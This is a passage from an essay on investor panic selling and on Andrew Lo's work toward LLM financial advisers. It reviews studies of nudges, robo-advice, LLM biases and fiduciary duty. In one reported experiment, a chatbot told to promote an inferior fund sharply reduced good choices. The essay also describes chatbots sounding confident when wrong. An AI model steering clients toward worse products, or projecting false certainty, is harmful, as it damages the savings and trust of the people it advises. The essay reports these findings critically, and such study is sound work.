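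Lo told MIT CSAIL Alliances about a former student who came up to him after a talk in 2013. The man had moved everything into cash in 2008 and was pleased to have avoided the later losses. He asked whether it was time to get back into the market. The Dow Jones index had fallen from above 14,000 to below 7,000 by the spring of 2009, and it finished 2013 above 16,000. Selling may have been a good decision, but waiting to reinvest made it a bad one.

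This suggests that prediction would be better used to identify which panic sellers will not return to the market. A brokerage already knows who has sold, and failing to return is common among them. Elkind and colleagues did not build a model to predict this, but if one were as accurate as their five-layer network is at predicting sales, about 63 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with half of 1 per cent of the network's.

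### Attempts to prevent the sale

The study did not test whether a warning would have changed anyone's mind. Pagliaro, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Investor Behavior Modeling by Analyzing Financial Advisor Notes*, came closer to an adviser's daily work. They used the notes that advisers at the investment company Vanguard wrote after each conversation to predict which clients would need coaching in volatile markets. They also did not test the coaching itself.

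Researchers who have tested remedies for panic selling have mostly given them to everyone. *Nudging against panic selling*, by Zokaei Ashtiani, Rieger and Stutz, reports an experiment with 219 university students. Letting students choose the risky investments in their own portfolios, within limits that kept the portfolios diversified, significantly reduced panic selling, apparently because people value what they have put together themselves. The result supports Jordan's objection to modelling errors, since the remedy required no forecast for any individual. But the students were not risking their retirement savings, so the result may not hold for investors who are.

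Studies of robo-advisers offer some evidence from longer periods. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week investment experiment in which automated advice made people more likely to stay in the market but not more likely to enter it. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines real employee savings plans in which a robo-adviser sent an alert whenever a portfolio drifted too far from its target. Savers who received the alerts stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. This is encouraging because keeping to a target after a crash usually means buying shares. However, the alerts responded to the portfolio, not to a forecast of the saver's behaviour.

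A field experiment with customers of an online bank shows how such help can misfire. In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), the researchers told half of the participants that past stock market returns had historically been almost no help in predicting later ones. Months later, during the Covid-19 crash, the informed customers who had originally expected prices to bounce back bought significantly less equity than similar customers who had not been told. The information was accurate, but it discouraged them from putting real money into stocks shortly before prices recovered.

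Lo's later work has moved towards conversations with chatbots. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found that a chatbot could weaken people's financial misconceptions, but they measured stated beliefs, not trades. No published trial appears to have used a forecast like Elkind and colleagues' to choose which investors to help and then counted how many of them sold.

Panic sales are so rare that such a trial would need a very large number of households. By a standard calculation, detecting a one-fifth reduction in sales among flagged households over a single month would take about 72,000 households with the warning and another 72,000 without it. This assumes the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A large brokerage could run a trial of that size, but few university researchers could. Testing a reminder to reinvest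 would take far fewer households. If 30.9 per cent of sellers would otherwise stay out of the market, about 820 sellers in each group would be enough to detect a one-fifth reduction in that share, though the researchers would have to wait several years for the result.

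## Language models as financial advisers, 2023 to 2026

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Lo asked it what he should do if he had just lost 25 per cent of his retirement portfolio. He told MIT CSAIL Alliances that most of the advice was predictable, such as reconsidering his tolerance for risk, but that ChatGPT also suggested dollar-cost averaging, which means investing a fixed sum at regular intervals whatever the price. Lo thought this was bad advice for many people, because asking frightened investors to put more money into a falling market ignores their emotional state. He tried an updated version a few months later and found the advice "spot on in every respect".

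This was an informal test with one question, but it persuaded Lo that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, might be able to advise people with too little money to interest financial firms. He says he had started thinking about using technology to support investors' decisions when he saw from the panic-selling data who was selling. He worried most about people like librarians and pharmacists, whose retirements would suffer if they sold in a crash and missed two or three years of recovery.

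Lo doesn't mention artificial stupidity in the podcast, so the connection with his 2019 essay is an interpretation. He still wanted to help investors who sell in a crash, and LLMs offered a possible new way to do so. They can learn a good deal about frightened investors from what people have written, so nobody would first have to produce the missing algorithmic account of behaviour. Lo said on the podcast that five years earlier he would not have suggested using AI for financial advice, except perhaps for calculations or to support a human adviser.

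### What Lo wants from an AI adviser

Lo and Jillian Ross, a researcher at MIT's computer science laboratory, set out their plans in "Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?" (2024), which appeared in the same journal as the 2019 essay. On the podcast, made before the 2024 US presidential election, Lo said that a good AI adviser has to know finance, tailor its advice to the client and earn the client's trust. He thought that LLMs already had much of the knowledge and were "almost there" on tailoring, provided they had the details that clients usually give a human adviser. He expected earning trust to be the hardest.

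This last condition retains most of Lo's 2019 argument. Lo pointed out that people who know what they should do often still need a coach or "a bit of a nudge". He said an AI could provide this if it understood the investor's psychology and emotional state as well as their goals. Such an understanding amounts to a model of the client, although he did not say it had to be written as an algorithm.

Lo estimated that about 80 per cent of financial advice is routine enough for software to handle. Human advisers could then concentrate on harder cases, such as an entrepreneur deciding what to do with her shares as her company goes public. He and his colleagues were preparing trials to compare clients of human advisers with clients of AI advisers. He first guessed that AI advisers would be in routine use within three to five years, but recent progress made him wonder whether some tools might be ready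 in about a year.

Lo was more cautious by June 2026. In *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, an interview with Woods (2026), he answered "no, not yet" when asked whether LLMs "have our back". He said that letting an AI agent make investments independently would be "a bad mistake at this time". For now, he recommends using LLMs to explore options and prepare for a conversation with a human adviser.

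### Whether LLMs make human mistakes

An adviser trained on human writing may pick up human mistakes. Ross, Yoon Kim and Lo tested for this in "LLM Economicus?" (2024), using utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the chooser wants it. Someone who counts a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain would value a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25. They would turn it down, even though it would earn them $25 on average. By varying the stakes, researchers can estimate how heavily a model weighs losses and compare the result with people's choices.

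Ross, Kim and Lo found that the models of the time did not behave quite like people or like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and that most were inconsistent across settings. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper among several that found a similar mixture. The models Ross, Kim and Lo tested are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a historical baseline.

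Later studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 LLMs to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The advice was generally suitable but showed signs of home bias, a preference for investments from the client's own country. A September 2026 CFA Institute report on nine OpenAI models found framing effects, in which the wording of a prompt changed the assessment. These effects were strongest in hypothetical cases about keeping clients and about drawdowns (falls in value from a peak), according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). If the same is true of chatbots that advise the public, their answers are least reliable during drawdowns, when frightened clients are most likely to ask for advice.

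A model with human biases might be of some use to Lo as a simulated client, because it could help predict what real clients will do. An adviser, however, has to predict clients' mistakes without making them too. Inconsistency is a problem whether the model acts as client or adviser.

### Confidence and emotional needs

Lo's main complaint about the advice itself is that LLMs sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. He told Woods that an LLM will always give an answer that "sounds authoritative, even if it's not". Evidence Investor described an experiment at the Wharton business school that supports his concern. Participants worked on short reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was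 wrong, but their confidence rose by about 12 points either way. The puzzles were not about investing, but a client who cannot check an LLM's financial advice is in much the same position.

According to MIT News, Lo told Peter Coy of the *Wall Street Journal* that he wants to build an adviser that tailors its advice to clients' needs, "including emotional needs". He plans to add specialised modules for human-like empathy, humility and fairness, and to release the model free to the public. The humility module would presumably have to make the adviser sound less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

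Chatbots may already have an emotional advantage over human advisers when clients feel ashamed. MIT Sloan's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang, who found that people who felt ashamed were more likely to prefer an AI assistant, even when they thought a human would be more competent. An investor who sold at the bottom of the last crash might admit it more readily to a chatbot than to a person, and any adviser would need to know about that sale to judge how much risk the investor can tolerate.

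### The duties of care and loyalty

A human financial adviser generally owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty. Care requires competent advice that suits the client, and loyalty requires putting the client's interests first. Lo and Ross discuss both in "My Co-Pilot, My Friend", a paper posted on the research archive SSRN. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), they compare LLMs with robo-advisers and propose research on "normative frameworks, compliance modules, and regulatory co-design". A compliance module might, for example, check each recommendation for a conflict of interest before the client sees it.

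Lo's earlier concern about panic selling fits under the duty of care. An adviser who puts a client in a portfolio that the client will probably sell in the next crash has arguably not been careful enough, even if the portfolio looks sensible on paper.

On the podcast, Lo was optimistic about loyalty, saying that "one single line of code" could instruct an AI to put the client first. He thought this much cleaner than telling a human adviser to forget about the annual bonus, but acknowledged that it would be just as easy to instruct the AI to put the firm first. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one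 fell from 64 to 34 per cent. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference, which is strong evidence for building loyalty into the adviser rather than relying on warnings.

Lo also points out that a human adviser who breaks the duty can face fines, lawsuits and sometimes prosecution, while an AI system cannot suffer in the same way. Woods quotes Lo telling CNBC that without accountability, the principle of acting in the client's best interest "has no teeth". The firm that runs the AI could still have to pay, but someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot may not have hired any adviser.

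Lo plans to train his model on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, which he calls "a fossil record" of attempts to exploit clients. This resembles his 2019 proposal, except that the records would now describe advisers' misconduct instead of investors' mistakes.

### What an ordinary assistant did for investors

The best evidence on real investors comes from Baldinger's *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026). She studied Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Her data link customers' conversations with the assistant to their trades and holdings. Her supervisor, Gupta, reports 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026).

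Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in their purchases with changes over the same period among investors who had not yet started. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a general fashion for index funds. After adoption, the share of new purchases that went into index funds rather than individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points, which Gupta describes as 23 per cent of the earlier average. That implies an increase from about 33 to 41 per cent.

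Baldinger also calculated each investor's "return loss", the expected return given up through poor diversification at a given level of risk. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. On $100,000, these reductions equal about $430 and $1,010 a year.

One difficulty is that people choose when to start using an assistant. An investor who has just decided to reorganize her portfolio might start using one that same week and then buy an index fund she already had in mind. There was no sign of a change before adoption, but that does not rule out a sudden decision.

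A better test came in December 2025, when the platform, for its own reasons, rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific investments. It reversed the change in January. The proportion of answers that recommended buying something specific rose from 18 to 33 per cent and then dropped to 6 per cent. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by 8. The fund share did not fall in proportion to the recommendations, but the timing makes it hard to argue that investors were simply following their own plans.

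Gupta describes an assistant built from general-purpose LLMs, standing instructions and the client's portfolio data, and mentions no explicit model of investor error. The investors' mistake, owning too few different companies, was visible in their accounts, and the LLMs could already recommend the standard remedy. Baldinger also found that people were more likely to follow answers that referred to their own holdings, but detected no effect from other personal information, such as their preferences. This gives some support to Lo's emphasis on tailoring, but nothing here suggests that the adviser needed to understand anyone's psychology.

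Poor diversification is an easier problem than panic selling, though, because an adviser can see it on an ordinary day and fix it with one or two trades. The study period did include a sharp fall in April 2025, when the S&P 500 dropped by about 12 per cent in four trading days after the American government announced new tariffs. This left the index 19 per cent below its February peak, but it had recovered by the end of June. The headline results combine many months and measure what people bought, so they do not show whether users of the assistant were less likely to sell in April. The answer might be hard to find even in Baldinger's data, because at the panic-selling rate of October 2008, 10,000 investors would make only about 31 panic sales in a month.

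*The Double-Edged Mind* offers a little evidence on whether LLMs help people stay in the market. In its online experiment with 374 participants, those with access to an LLM were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to remain invested. The paper's title also mentions stronger "confirmation-seeking", so some participants may have been looking for support for what they already believed. This tendency could be dangerous in a crash if an investor asks an LLM for reasons to sell.

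The advice also depends on the question. In Baldinger's data, when the investor had not mentioned a particular investment, about 90 per cent of buy recommendations were for funds. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, instead collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs. The resulting portfolios were undiversified and leaned towards companies with a lot of media attention.

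Even good advice could cause trouble if everyone receives it. One Vanguard fund that covers the whole American stock market accounted for 54 per cent of the assistant's recommendations. An assistant that gave millions of frightened investors the same suggestion could disrupt prices, just as Jordan's airport app became harmful when it sent every driver down the same road.

### Advice over a simulated lifetime

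Choukhmane and colleagues studied the financial advice that GPT-5.2 gives. They recruited about 1,000 American adults and had each write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, the program picked a prompt written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's own figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's wages, job losses and market returns at random.

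The researchers compared the results with life cycle theory, which holds that people should save in good years to keep their spending fairly steady in bad years and in retirement. The LLM did well on the main points. More than 99 per cent of the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and their average share of wealth in stocks was around 65 per cent, declining after age 45. They typically retired with over $1 million. The LLM also raised subjects people had not asked about. Only 6 per cent of the survey participants mentioned accessible cash, but the LLM did so in 83 per cent of its answers, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

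The LLM handled setbacks less well. When simulated people lost their jobs, its advice led them to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings to draw on. Retired people spent too little of their wealth. The LLM also tended not to rebalance portfolios after market movements. For example, if an investor has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and share prices fall by a third, she is left with $40,000 in each and must move $8,000 into shares to return to her original 60 per cent. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the advice on spending but did not increase rebalancing.

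Some of these failings may have arisen because the LLM had no memory of earlier years, used low reasoning effort and had to answer in 200 words or fewer. A bigger limitation for Lo's argument is that the simulated people always did what they were told, so none of them sold everything in a crash and then ignored the next year's advice. The study shows that a client who follows the advice would do well, but it doesn't cover the disobedient clients Lo's 2019 essay was about.

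The wording of prompts also mattered. Using only prompts written by men led to about 5 per cent more wealth at retirement than using only those written by women, a difference of nearly $60,000 according to Stanford GSB. To find out why, the researchers added a randomly chosen gender to prompts that had not mentioned one. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from men and women writing different prompts, and one-third from the LLM treating the same prompt differently. Fieberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence of gender discrimination in the models they tested.

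Other research gives a less favourable view of how LLMs handle risk. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which nine LLMs and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the LLMs were more cautious than the professionals, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, which weakens the case for accepting lower returns to keep an investor from panicking.

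### The essay's title in 2026

When Lo wrote his essay, language models could produce a plausible paragraph but were unreliable at simple arithmetic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

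Lo's title suggested that artificial intelligence might be less useful and less challenging than artificial stupidity. Progress on this scale makes the claim about usefulness harder to defend, since machines can now do much that Lo could not have expected in 2019, and Baldinger's investors benefited from general-purpose models. The proof is less informative about difficulty, because automatic checking lets an AI system tell clearly whether it has succeeded. No such check exists for whether an investor was right to sell, and it may take years to find out whether she regrets it.
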